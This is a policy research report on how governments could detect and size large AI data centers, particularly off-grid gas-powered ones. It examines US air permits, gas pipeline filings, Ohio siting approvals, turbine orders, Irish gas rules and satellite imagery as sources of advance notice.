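Plans for grid connection vary just as much among the planned sites. The connection request for Liberty's West Texas campus probably came well before its planned start. Meta's El Paso plant will run off-grid for years, and the Shackelford developers have announced no plan to connect. A rule triggered by requests may therefore catch most bridge-power projects but miss some of the largest, and there are too few available cases to estimate the share it would miss.

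In February 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would force data centers to use power sources separate from the grid (Davidson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*). If Congress passed such a requirement, the data centers it covered would have little reason to file load requests, and a notice rule based on those requests would lose most of its value.

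### What three senators had to ask

In March 2026 three Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Chris Van Hollen, opened an inquiry into twelve planned data centers that would run on large new gas plants. They wrote to eight companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Crusoe and Fermi America, and asked for answers by March 27.

According to EIN Presswire's *Whitehouse, Heinrich, and Van Hollen Probe AI Companies*, the senators asked the companies why they had chosen to rely entirely or mainly on gas, whether they would capture carbon dioxide or buy gas with low methane emissions, and what financial return they expected. The inquiry was about pollution and climate change. The published summary mentions no questions about the number of chips or the date when computing would start, both of which an agency monitoring AI would have had to ask for.

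The senators needed the companies to cooperate because Whitehouse and Heinrich are the senior minority members of their committees, and the minority normally cannot issue subpoenas on its own.

Later that month Whitehouse wrote to the US Environmental Protection Agency to ask what it had known about xAI's plans to run turbines without permits before the company applied for permits for its permanent turbines, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

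The senators already had detailed figures for one project, GW Ranch in Texas. EIN Presswire reports that its air permit allows 12,000 tons of harmful pollutants and more than 30 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The senators attributed the project to its developer, Pacifico Energy, and their list of companies did not include Amazon, which is now known to be behind the site.

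## Can air-pollution permits give notice instead?

The senators had figures for GW Ranch because a gas plant of that size needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid. Air permits can reveal off-grid sites that a rule based on grid connection misses. But US air law regulates pollution, so a cleaner plant can be much larger before the strictest rules apply, and some plants need no air permit.

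### The US permit system, step by step

The Clean Air Act is the main federal law on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes national rules under it, and state or local agencies issue most of the permits.

A builder starts by calculating the plant's potential to emit. Unless a legal limit restricts the plant's hours, the calculation normally assumes that every generator runs at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year.

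The builder then compares the result with the threshold for a "major" source of pollution. According to EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), the threshold in areas that meet national air standards is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, or 100 tons for industries on a list. The list includes large plants that burn fuel to make steam, and EPA counts combined-cycle plants among them. It does not include piston engines or turbines without a steam stage, so the 250-ton threshold applies to most machines that data centers buy. In areas that fail a standard, the threshold is 100 tons or less, and for nitrogen oxides it can be as low as 10 tons where smog is worst.

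A major source needs a permit before construction starts, under a program called New Source Review. The applicant must model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and install strong pollution controls, and the public can comment before the agency decides. Plants below the major-source threshold are "minor" sources, which may need a simpler state permit or none, depending on the state. Mississippi requires construction permits for minor sources too, unless they fall into one of fifteen exempt categories, according to the NAACP complaint against xAI.

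Major sources also need a Title V operating permit, but a new plant can usually apply for it up to 12 months after it starts running, so this permit gives no advance warning. Mississippi also requires the owner to certify to the state that construction is complete before starting the plant. This step is more useful because a monitoring agency would know from it that the generators are about to run.

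### What an application discloses

An air-permit application normally names the owner, includes a site plan and lists the number, model and capacity of the generators, which regulators need in order to check the emissions estimate. An application for a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, for instance, covered 36 piston engines of 11.2 MW each, or about 400 MW in total. Air regulators have no reason to ask how many chips the site will hold, who will use them or when computing will start.

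This information is still more reliable than most company announcements. Many of the developers in Cleanview's February count had promised a mix of energy sources, including renewables, in press releases. When Thomas and his colleagues checked permits and equipment deals, about 75% of the generating equipment they could identify, or 23 GW, ran on natural gas.

The owner's name is less helpful, because the applicant may be a power company, as at Shackelford, or a little-known subsidiary, as in Southaven. An investigator could instead look for large new gas plants with no obvious utility or factory to supply, then check for a data center nearby.

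### From tons of pollution to megawatts

The xAI case provides enough figures to show how loosely the 250-ton threshold tracks computing. The NAACP estimates that 27 temporary turbines in Southaven, with a capacity of 495 MW, could release 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Running full-time, that is:

1,700 tons × 2,000 lb = 3.4 million lb a year

495 MW × 8,760 hours = 4.34 million MWh a year

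3.4 million lb ÷ 4.34 million MWh ≈ 0.78 lb per MWh

At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons (500,000 lb) at about 73 MW.

The permit for the permanent Southaven plant allows 423 tons a year from 1,200 MW, or about 0.08 lb per MWh. A plant with the same pollution controls could reach about 710 MW before it crossed the 250-ton line.

| Threshold for nitrogen oxides | Where it applies | Size at 0.78 lb per MWh | Size at 0.08 lb per MWh |
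|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tons a year | Engines and turbines without a steam stage, in areas that meet air standards | 73 MW | 710 MW |
| 100 tons a year | Combined-cycle plants in those areas; any plant in an area with a moderate smog problem | 29 MW | 284 MW |
| 25 tons a year | Any plant in an area with a severe smog problem | 7 MW | 71 MW |

At Shackelford's ratio of 1.5 to 1.84 MW of generators per megawatt of IT capacity, 73 MW of generators would support 40 to 49 MW of computing equipment, and 710 MW would support roughly 390 to 470 MW. A data center at the same legal threshold could therefore run about 40,000 H100s or more than 400,000.

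The threshold applies to each pollutant separately, so a plant may reach it for another pollutant first. The NAACP estimates that the temporary turbines could also release 580 tons of carbon monoxide and 180 tons of fine particles a year. At those rates, a plant would reach 250 tons a year of carbon monoxide at about 213 MW and of fine particles at about 690 MW. Catalysts can remove much of the carbon monoxide, but the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides doesn't remove fine particles. Fine particles may therefore determine how large a very clean turbine plant can be before it reaches the threshold.

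A builder can also stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on emissions or running hours, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. Halving the permitted hours doubles the capacity that fits under 250 tons. Controls and limits like these are good for the neighbours, but they can let a large data center's power plant qualify for a permit that gets less public scrutiny.

### Temporary turbines and the January 2026 rule

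In January 2026 EPA issued new emission limits for gas turbines, with a special category for temporary ones. Some summaries make the change sound like an exemption from permits. National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality*, for example, describes the category as "relief from full regulation" under the emission limits "and related NSR permitting".

The rule itself, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), is narrower. A temporary turbine may burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel per hour, enough to generate roughly 80 to 100 MW, far more than the 16 MW trailer-mounted model that Vantage uses in Virginia. It may stay at one location for up to 24 months after it starts operating. Its exhaust may contain up to 25 parts per million (ppm) of nitrogen oxides when it burns natural gas. The limit is 5 ppm for new large turbines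 that run more than 45% of the time, according to EPA's fact sheet on the rule, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

EPA tried to stop companies from using the temporary category indefinitely. Replacing one temporary turbine with another does not extend the 24-month period, and moving a turbine within the site does not restart it. If a turbine stays more than 24 months, EPA treats it as if it had never been temporary, so the owner could be liable for breaking the normal limits from the first day.

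Much of the paperwork stays at the site. The owner must keep a certificate that the turbine meets the 25 ppm limit and have the turbine tested at least once every five years. These records would help an inspector who was already there, but they would not alert anyone that the turbine had arrived.

Temporary turbines are still stationary sources under the rule, even if they are mounted on a vehicle, so they count toward a site's potential to emit. EPA considered exempting them completely but decided against it, partly because it had no other emission standards to apply to them. At the Southaven emission rate, five 16 MW turbines running full-time would cross the 250-ton threshold, and the builder would need a major permit before construction. A federal judge reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, ruling that xAI's trailer-mounted turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's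 rules.

EPA did make permitting easier in other ways. It suggested that states create general permits for temporary turbines, or issue permits by rule. For a major source, the agency reviewing the permit can leave temporary emissions out of part of the air-quality analysis. EPA also exempted turbines from Title V operating permits if they are not major sources. EPA's own explanation applies this exemption to all such turbines, although Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) describes it as covering only certain "low use" turbines.

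A larger gap could open later. The rule's exclusion for portable turbines will take effect only if EPA writes separate standards for them as "nonroad engines", a class that includes portable equipment. If that happens, the manufacturer would certify the turbine, and the site would not need a permit for the turbine's emissions. A company could then bring in hundreds of megawatts of portable turbines without creating an air-permit record.

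### Minor permits and backup generators

States have a lot of freedom in how they handle minor sources. A general permit sets standard conditions for a class of equipment, and a builder who meets them can sign up without an individual review. A permit by rule gives permission automatically, sometimes after a short registration. Even an individual approval can be quick. Texas took six days at Abilene, which gave outsiders almost no time to find the application.

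Federal rules currently require public notice for minor air-pollution permits. The permitting agency must make the builder's information and its own analysis available locally, advertise the application prominently and allow 30 days for comments, according to ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*. In July 2026, EPA proposed letting state and local agencies decide "whether, when, and to what extent" the public takes part (EPA, *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, 2026).

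EPA's proposal could cover the tractor-trailer-sized diesel generators that data centers use, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Under Trump plan, states could slash public participation for many air permits* (2026). EPA says the proposal would not weaken emission standards. Environmentalists object that it would silence communities, according to Chemnick's *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits* (2026). The proposal drew more than 4,200 comments and was not final by October 6, according to Jones's *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (2026).

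A national agency that could read the states' files would lose little under this proposal, because builders would still have to apply for permits. Journalists, researchers and foreign governments would lose much more, because they depend on public notices.

EPA guidance has long allowed companies to assume that an emergency backup generator runs 500 hours a year when they calculate its potential to emit. If the owner later runs it full-time, it could release more than 17 times the pollution estimated in the permit file. The file would still show the generator's capacity, but an official reading it would reasonably assume that the data center relied on the grid.

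This matters less for a notice rule than for air quality. Nearly every large data center has backup generators, so permits for those generators can reveal grid-connected sites as well as self-powered ones, but they can't reliably show which is which.

### The Vineland case

Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, rents the Vineland data center from its builder, DataOne, and uses it to supply computing to Microsoft. The companies plan up to 300 MW of IT capacity. Only about 5 MW of the site's power would come from the grid, according to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*. A notice rule with a 50 or 75 MW threshold would have missed the site if it counted only grid power.

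The air-permit application for 36 engines gave a much better idea of the site's size. Neither Cleanview nor the news organisation Floodlight dates the application, but it had evidently reached New Jersey's environmental regulator by March 2026. Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the site had 50 MW of IT capacity in July, enough for about 57,000 H100-equivalents, so the application gave at least four months' warning of the remaining 250 MW. It may have come too late for the first 50 MW, because Nebius says it delivered its first computing capacity to Microsoft in November 2025.

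The regulator then asked whether DataOne's plant and a neighbouring glass factory were under "common control". If so, they might count as a single source of pollution and face a stricter federal process, which could add one or two years. New Jersey can also refuse permits for new facilities in communities it classes as overburdened, including Vineland. DataOne withdrew the application in May 2026 and switched to 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells.

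Fuel cells don't burn their gas, so they release very little of the pollution that triggers a permit. A Bloom official told Vineland's planning board that New Jersey exempts fuel cells from air permits, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. If she is right, DataOne can replace the engines without a new application, and the best official record of the site's power supply is now a withdrawn application that describes the engines rather than the fuel cells. Other states may treat fuel cells differently. In New Mexico, the developer of a large data center complex called Project Jupiter applied for an air permit in 2026 even though it had switched to Bloom cells.

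Meanwhile, a third set of machines was powering the site. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reported that DataOne had brought in 62 gas generators without permits. Based on maintenance logs, the first apparently started in October 2025. The regulator noticed the generators about nine months later, during an inspection on July 29, 2026. At least 45 were running when Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site, apparently in August.

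Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that DataOne needed a final permit before bringing the generators to the site. The regulator said it had not finished deciding whether the company had complied. DataOne said it was committed to meeting all permit requirements but did not answer questions about the generators.

The evidence on whether the generators were running in early 2026 is mixed. Thermal images analysed by the data company SynMax in March showed no heat from the data center, but residents recorded a persistent hum that month. The generators may have been running only at times, or producing too little heat to stand out. Regulators had a detailed application for one power plant but did not know about another already on the site.

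### Carbon dioxide as a better measure

The Bloom official confirmed that the Vineland fuel cells would still release about 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year. If all 328 MW ran full-time, that would be about 760 lb per MWh. A gas turbine that is 33% to 40% efficient releases roughly 1,000 to 1,200 lb per MWh.

The highest of these carbon dioxide rates is about 1.6 times the lowest, while the two plants planned or running in Southaven differ tenfold in nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Carbon dioxide depends mainly on how much gas a plant burns, and the usual pollution controls don't remove it. A permit threshold based on carbon dioxide would therefore track a gas plant's power output much more closely than one based on nitrogen oxides. US law does not require permits on this basis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major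 source.

### Building before the permit arrives

Under the current New Source Review rules, a builder generally can't lay foundations or underground pipes for a major source's generating units before getting a permit. In May 2026, EPA proposed allowing pre-permit work on parts of a site that don't emit pollution, such as concrete pads, utility connections and some buildings. The comment period ended on June 29. In *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*, Jones (2026) reported in October that some of the year's EPA actions were still proposals, and EPA doesn't appear to have finalized this one since.

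The builder would still need a permit before installing the generators, and would bear the cost if the agency refused it. But the builder could apply much later in the project. Keri Powell, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, warned in Truthout's *Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers* that a gas plant could be nearly complete by the time regulators decided on its permit. If a builder applied that late, a notice rule based on applications might give a few months of warning instead of a year or more.

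The change would not reach every state at once. National Law Review explains that some states automatically follow the current federal rules, while others would need to take further steps. Mississippi adopted the federal rules as they stood in December 2023, so it would probably have to update its own.

Some builders already start before they have final permits. The Sierra Club (2026), which opposes the Vineland project, says construction there began in early 2025 without final state permits.

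Off-grid plants may disappear from another federal record. Jones reports that EPA issued guidance on July 27, 2026 stating that its Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to "islanded" power plants. Plants in that program report their hourly emissions and output to EPA, which publishes the data. The reports start only when a plant runs, so they wouldn't have given advance notice, but they could have shown how much power an off-grid data center was using.

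### Europe's threshold counts fuel

The Industrial Emissions Directive, the European Union's main law on industrial pollution, has a threshold that suits a notice rule better. It requires a permit for a site whose combustion equipment can together burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more, measured as heat. For turbines with an efficiency of 33% to 40%, that is about 17 to 20 MW of electricity. At Shackelford's ratio of generators to computing equipment, that would support 9 to 13 MW of IT capacity, or about 9,000 to 13,000 H100s.

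Better pollution controls don't raise this threshold. A very clean 700 MW turbine plant, which might count as a minor source in the United States, would be about 35 times the European threshold. Backup generators count toward it too, which is why Ireland's environmental regulator licenses large data centers that take their everyday power from the grid. A second directive covers smaller equipment, down to 1 MW of fuel input, and requires national authorities to keep a public register of it.

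The European system also has gaps. The Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit before a site operates, so national planning rules determine the timing of any notice before construction. The directive also defines a combustion plant as equipment that oxidises fuel "in order to use the heat thus generated". A site that ran entirely on fuel cells would probably fall outside that definition.

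## What do gas pipelines, power-plant approvals and equipment orders reveal?

A data center that avoids an air permit by using fuel cells still needs a large, steady supply of gas. Its builder may also need state approval for the power plant, and someone has to order the equipment. Each step can leave records, though outsiders can't always read them or connect them to a data center.

### The gas a 500 MW plant needs

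Engineers describe a plant's fuel use by its heat rate, the fuel energy in British thermal units (Btu) that it burns to make one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes national averages. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives 9,179 Btu per kWh for gas-fired piston engines in 2016, an efficiency of about 37%. At full output all day, a 500 MW engine plant would burn:

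500,000 kW × 24 hours = 12 million kWh a day

12 million kWh × 9,179 Btu per kWh ≈ 110 billion Btu a day

Pipeline companies usually sell gas by the dekatherm, which is 1 million Btu, or roughly 1,000 cubic feet. The plant would therefore need about 110,000 dekatherms a day. Other machines need more or less:

| Machine | Btu per kWh | Efficiency | Dekatherms a day for 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine on its own | 11,214 | 30% | 135,000 |
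| Piston engine | 9,179 | 37% | 110,000 |
| New combined-cycle plant | Up to 7,000 | At least 49% | Up to 84,000 |
| Bloom fuel cell | About 6,000–7,000 | 49–57% | 72,000–84,000 |

The turbine figure is also a 2016 average. EIA considers less than 7,000 Btu per kWh typical for the newest combined-cycle plants. EIA's efficiencies look lower than those manufacturers advertise, partly because EIA counts heat that escapes in water vapour.

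Local gas networks, built mainly for homes and small businesses, can rarely carry this much gas. According to experts cited in Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026), 400 million cubic feet would heat Española, a New Mexico town of just over 10,000 people, for a winter. The 500 MW engine plant would burn that in less than four days. So the builder usually needs a new branch, called a lateral, from a high-pressure pipeline. It also needs a contract that reserves space in the pipeline, because customers without one can lose their supply on cold days. A former factory or power station may already have both, and reusing them might leave no new record.

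Because idle spare generators burn no gas, the amount of gas a builder reserves should be a better guide to the site's future use than a count of its generators.

### Who approves the pipeline

Under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, FERC reviews pipelines that carry gas between states, according to Legal 500's *FERC Proposes Streamlined Environmental Review For Natural Gas Projects* (2026). A pipeline company's application is public and normally gives the route, daily capacity, cost and schedule. Smaller projects can use a "blanket certificate", a standing permission that dates from the 1980s, as Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas* explains. The company gives notice and can build if nobody objects. If it can't resolve an objection within 30 days, it needs a certificate for that project, which requires more detailed filings and takes longer.

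State regulators normally oversee pipelines that stay within one state, and their rules vary. Texas requires an operating permit but doesn't approve the route. This gap is serious because Texas has several of the largest planned off-grid sites and plenty of its own gas.

A private pipeline from a neighbouring gas field may need only safety and local permits. Diamondback, an oil and gas producer, is one of Vistra's partners in the plant near Midland, so that plant's fuel may never enter an interstate pipeline.

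Pipeline contracts are harder to see than the pipelines themselves. Interstate pipeline companies must publish lists of the customers that reserve space, but a listed customer may be a gas trader that supplies many sites. Contracts for pipelines within a single state are often private.

### The New Mexico pipeline

Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is a Stargate site with a planned 2.45 GW power plant. On January 29, 2026, the pipeline company Energy Transfer asked FERC for quick approval of the "Green Chile Project", a lateral pipeline to supply the site. The line would be 17 or 18 miles long, cost $60 million and carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, according to Source NM's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026).

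That volume gives a fair estimate of the plant's size, even to someone who doesn't know which machines it will use. It would supply about 1.5 GW of turbines, 1.8 GW of piston engines or 2.4 to 2.8 GW of Bloom fuel cells running constantly. That range of 1.5 to 2.8 GW is much narrower than the tenfold range from nitrogen oxides. The filing also remained useful after the project switched to fuel cells, because they still need the gas.

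Filings to FERC also point to the company that will use the site, Oracle, which joined Energy Transfer in asking for more time to complete the paperwork and for fast approval.

New Mexico's refusal covers only a small part of the pipeline's route, although Cleanview wrote in June that the state had blocked the pipeline. Energy Transfer had asked to cross 0.63 miles of state trust land. The State Land Office refused on March 20 and told the company to find another route, according to Source NM's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026) reported that the land commissioner refused again in July, saying the line would benefit the project's investors and not state lands. The federal Bureau of Land Management had approved a 16-mile stretch in May, after a review that took 14 days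 instead of the usual year.

FERC also caused a delay. Its staff objected in April because the application did not include confirmation that the work would not affect historic sites. In August, Energy Transfer said it expected the pipeline to be delayed until 2027.

FERC's staff later concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. The New Mexico Supreme Court also cleared the way for permitting of the Project Jupiter site to resume in September, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

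On October 5, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told FERC that its review should also cover the data center. He wrote that the pipeline has "no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter", according to Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026). The 12 states supporting the pipeline argue that the data center is outside FERC's authority. If they are right, FERC can learn from a pipeline application that a data center exists, but has little reason to ask what is inside the data center.

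FERC was still reviewing the pipeline in October. The pipeline is not among the five approvals in BIC Magazine's November article, *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects*.

The application came fairly late for an early warning. Energy Transfer originally wanted to finish the pipeline by August, seven months after applying. Delays have stretched that to at least 11 months, but an unopposed project would have given much less notice.

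False alarms would be common, because most new pipelines serve something else. One of the November approvals covers an expansion in Madison County, Mississippi, that includes a delivery lateral and can carry 125,000 dekatherms a day. That is enough to fuel about 570 MW of piston engines, but BIC Magazine doesn't name the customer, which could be a utility, a factory or a data center. An agency would have to look up each project's delivery point and see what is being built there.

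### Ireland's gas applications

Gas Networks Ireland (GNI), which runs the Irish gas network, classes its largest applicants as "Industrial Customers", meaning those that need more than 50 MW of gas, measured as heat, in their peak hour. The European Union's threshold for air permits is also 50 MW.

*CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Philip Lee, reports that GNI had 17 pending applications of this size in August 2025, with a combined peak demand of 5,466 MW of heat. Piston engines could turn that much gas into about 2,000 MW of electricity. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) describes all 17 as planned data centers, but the class also includes power stations, so fewer than 17 may be data centers.

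Only ten of the 17 applicants had planning permission, and they accounted for less than half of the gas. The others may never build. GNI can't refuse a connection because of possible future shortages, so it has little power to filter out weak projects.

The Commission for Regulation of Utilities worries that these customers could cause gas shortages in a severe winter. In June, CRU (2026) proposed requiring new customers of this size to accept a connection that GNI can interrupt when supplies are tight. The proposal included a discount, but the regulator has since ruled out cheaper gas for data centers, as Ní Aodha reported in *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (2026). It's unclear whether the discount will remain.

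The proposal exempts generators that sell into the electricity market. According to Arthur Cox's *Energy and Infrastructure* (2026), the exemption includes a data center's own generators if they have a separate connection and meter. Interruptible gas connections would therefore go mainly to sites that burn the gas for their own use, so a data center with one would probably be running on private power.

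Such sites should be rare, because Irish government policy doesn't support off-grid data centers that run mainly on fossil fuels. Under electricity rules introduced in December 2025, a data center that wants 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more from the grid must provide enough generation to cover its whole demand. The generators need their own grid connection, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's Data Centre Connections*. A large gas-powered site would normally apply for two electricity connections and one gas connection, so an agency could compare the three applications.

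Those electricity rules face a court challenge. In November the regulator's lawyers told the High Court that adopting the rules had not breached climate law, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

### Power plants before Ohio's siting board

Many US states have a board that decides whether and where a company may build a large power plant. In Ohio, a plant of 50 MW or more needs the board's approval even if it will never connect to the grid. For example, the board approved the 350 MW Apollo plant in Wood County, which "will not be physically connected to the electric power grid", according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant* (2026).

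| Plant | MW | Approved | Customer, as officials or the press describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates North | 200 | September 2025 | An adjacent data center |
| PowerConneX New Albany 2 | 216 | November 2025 | A data center in New Albany |
| Apollo | 350 | February 2026 | An adjacent data center, which serves Meta |
| Bluegrass | 800 | February 2026 | "Dedicated nearby third-party facilities" |
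| Socrates the Younger | 250 | June 2026 | Sidecat, an affiliate of Meta |

The details come from the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025) and its Apollo notice, Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Board Approves “Behind the Meter” Power Plant Near Columbus* (2025), Scioto Post's *OPSB Approves Fayette County Power Plant, Youngstown Transmission Line* (2026), and the American Public Power Association.

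These records are much easier to use than an air permit, because Ohio's board often states in its notices that a plant will serve a data center. The board also handles fuel cells. The state's utility commission, PUCO, lists a 73 MW fuel-cell plant among its cases. That kind of project might not need an air permit in New Jersey.

A company's notice can give reasonably long warning of a new plant. Construction Owners reports that Williams, the pipeline company building Apollo, filed its notice on November 5, 2025, and had approval three months later. Williams aims to have the first 150 MW running by July 2027, 20 months after the filing, and the full 350 MW by October, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Will-Power 3rd OH Facebook Gas-Fired Plant Begins Const. Any Time*. But Construction Owners also reports that non-disclosure agreements surrounded the project, so residents learned less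 than the officials who handled it.

The files can still leave it unclear how many plants there are. Marcellus Drilling News describes a PowerConneX plant that grew from 120 MW in February 2025 to 216 MW in June. But state records list a 120 MW PowerConneX plant under one case number, while the plant approved in November has another number and "New Albany 2" in its name. There may be two plants totaling 336 MW instead of one that grew.

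Withdrawals are also hard to interpret. On the day it approved the PowerConneX plant, the Ohio Power Siting Board (2025) also considered a request to withdraw an application for a plant called Millersport. But PUCO's list of projects announced in 2026 includes a 1,300 MW behind-the-meter plant at Millersport, which could be the same project redesigned or a different one.

### States with little or no review

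Texas has no equivalent of Ohio's board, and its counties have little power over land use. Shackelford's power plant therefore needed an air permit but no state approval of its location. Some cities can use zoning to control where plants are built, but developers can choose land outside city limits.

Other states have removed existing reviews. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, lets the state certify large data centers and "microgrid" districts, where private plants supply local customers. Counties and cities can't use their zoning or noise rules to stop a certified project. An agency with access to state files could still learn of a project from its certification application, but local hearings would no longer alert the public.

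A 2025 New Hampshire law similarly exempts off-grid electricity suppliers from utility regulation. Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would exempt fully off-grid suppliers from federal utility regulation. Supporters of such laws want to let companies build quickly without passing costs on to other customers. But the laws remove some of the paperwork that could reveal a site with no grid connection request.

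### Nuclear licences

A company that wants to build a reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whether or not the reactor will supply the grid. The application is mostly public and describes the site and the reactor in detail. Companies typically file it years before the reactor generates any electricity.

A reactor licence application is weak evidence that a data center will follow. Fermi America applied in June 2025 for a licence for the four reactors it plans at Project Matador, and a year later it still had no tenant. An application can also come too late to help. If the data center runs on gas for several years first, its computers may be old by the time the reactors start.

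A data center beside an existing reactor doesn't need a new reactor licence, so this record would probably have revealed little about Amazon's campus at Susquehanna.

### Orders for turbines and engines

Only a few companies make large generators, and Thomas reports that turbine makers quote waits as long as five to seven years. Someone with access to their order books might learn of a power plant before the builder has bought the land. An order normally specifies the model, number of machines, price and delivery dates.

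Manufacturers and buyers hold the records of equipment orders, and the public sees only what they choose to announce. Companies often want to announce large orders to impress investors. Thomas and his colleagues found deals with manufacturers such as GE Vernova, Caterpillar, Siemens and Doosan at two-thirds of the projects they studied.

An agency looking for unknown sites would probably not match that success rate. Cleanview already knew about the projects when it searched for their equipment. The agency would have to start with an order and work out where the machines were going, which is much harder when the buyer has several sites or has not chosen one.

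An agency that watched only the established turbine companies would have missed a data center developer's $1.25 billion turbine order from Boom Supersonic. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power generation product before. It identified the buyer as Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, but Crusoe builds in several places, so knowing the buyer isn't enough to tell where the turbines will run. A maker new to this market may also deliver late or not at all.

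Rental companies make orders harder to trace. When Solaris, xAI's supplier, buys a turbine, the manufacturer knows that Solaris is the customer, but Solaris may send the turbine to an oil field one year and a data center the next. The rental contract is then the useful record, but it may be signed only weeks before the turbine starts.

When equipment is resold, the original order can lead an investigator to the wrong company. Fermi's six new turbines, for example, were first ordered for another company's project. Resale can also cause double-counting. Anthropic reportedly took over existing orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, and a tracker that counted both the original orders and the takeover would record 3.4 GW.

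Some buyers stay anonymous, and others have a power company buy the machines for them. VoltaGrid ordered the engines for Shackelford, and the public still doesn't know which AI company will use the Midland plant. Orders also produce false alarms, because utilities buy many of the same machines and a developer can order turbines before it has a customer.

A data center built beside an existing power station may leave none of the records in the table below, because the gas supply, approvals and equipment are already in place.

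| Record | Lead time | Coverage | Publicity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas supply | Seven months planned in New Mexico, longer after delays | Nearly all new gas plants, including fuel cells; misses nuclear power and sites with enough existing supply | Interstate pipeline applications are public; contracts and lines within a state often aren't | Common, because most new pipelines serve other users |
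| Power-plant approval | About 20 months for Apollo in Ohio; years for reactors | Good in Ohio above 50 MW; weak in Texas and in states with exemptions | Usually public, though the customer may be unnamed | Moderate; developers withdraw or change some projects |
| Equipment order | Up to five to seven years for new turbines; weeks for rentals | Deals found at two-thirds of known projects; probably fewer for unknown ones | Private unless the maker or buyer announces it | Common, because of resale, utility orders and projects without customers |

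## What can be seen from outside, if the builder or host state does not cooperate?

Ohio publishes its power plant approvals, so anyone can read them. If a state kept its permits, gas contracts and land records secret, other governments would have to rely mainly on satellite images, chip makers' sales records and people who know about the site.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need no permission from the suspected country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

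### Recognising a data center from above

The main building of a data center looks much like a warehouse from above, with a large, flat, pale roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. The cooling units stand on the roof or around the building and usually have fans on top. The backup generators, mostly diesel, look like a row of boxes along the side. The substation, where grid power arrives, usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, although in China it is often inside a building.

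Analysts need images with a resolution of 50 cm or better to see these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, small enough to show land clearing and large new buildings.

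An off-grid site might lack two of the three features. Epoch expects a substation because nearly every site that starts on its own power later joins the grid, but a site that never joins doesn't need a grid substation. Such a site may also have few diesel generators if spare gas engines provide the backup. An analyst would then depend on the cooling equipment and the gas plant. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators, have round exhaust stacks, and normally stand in rows facing the same way.

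Ordinary images can sometimes show whether a data center is running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts judged that one building was in use because moving fans had left coloured smears in the image.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates the size of the computing equipment. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its footprint and the number and width of its fans. The calculation is then:

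IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch assumes a peak PUE (the PUE at maximum power) of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

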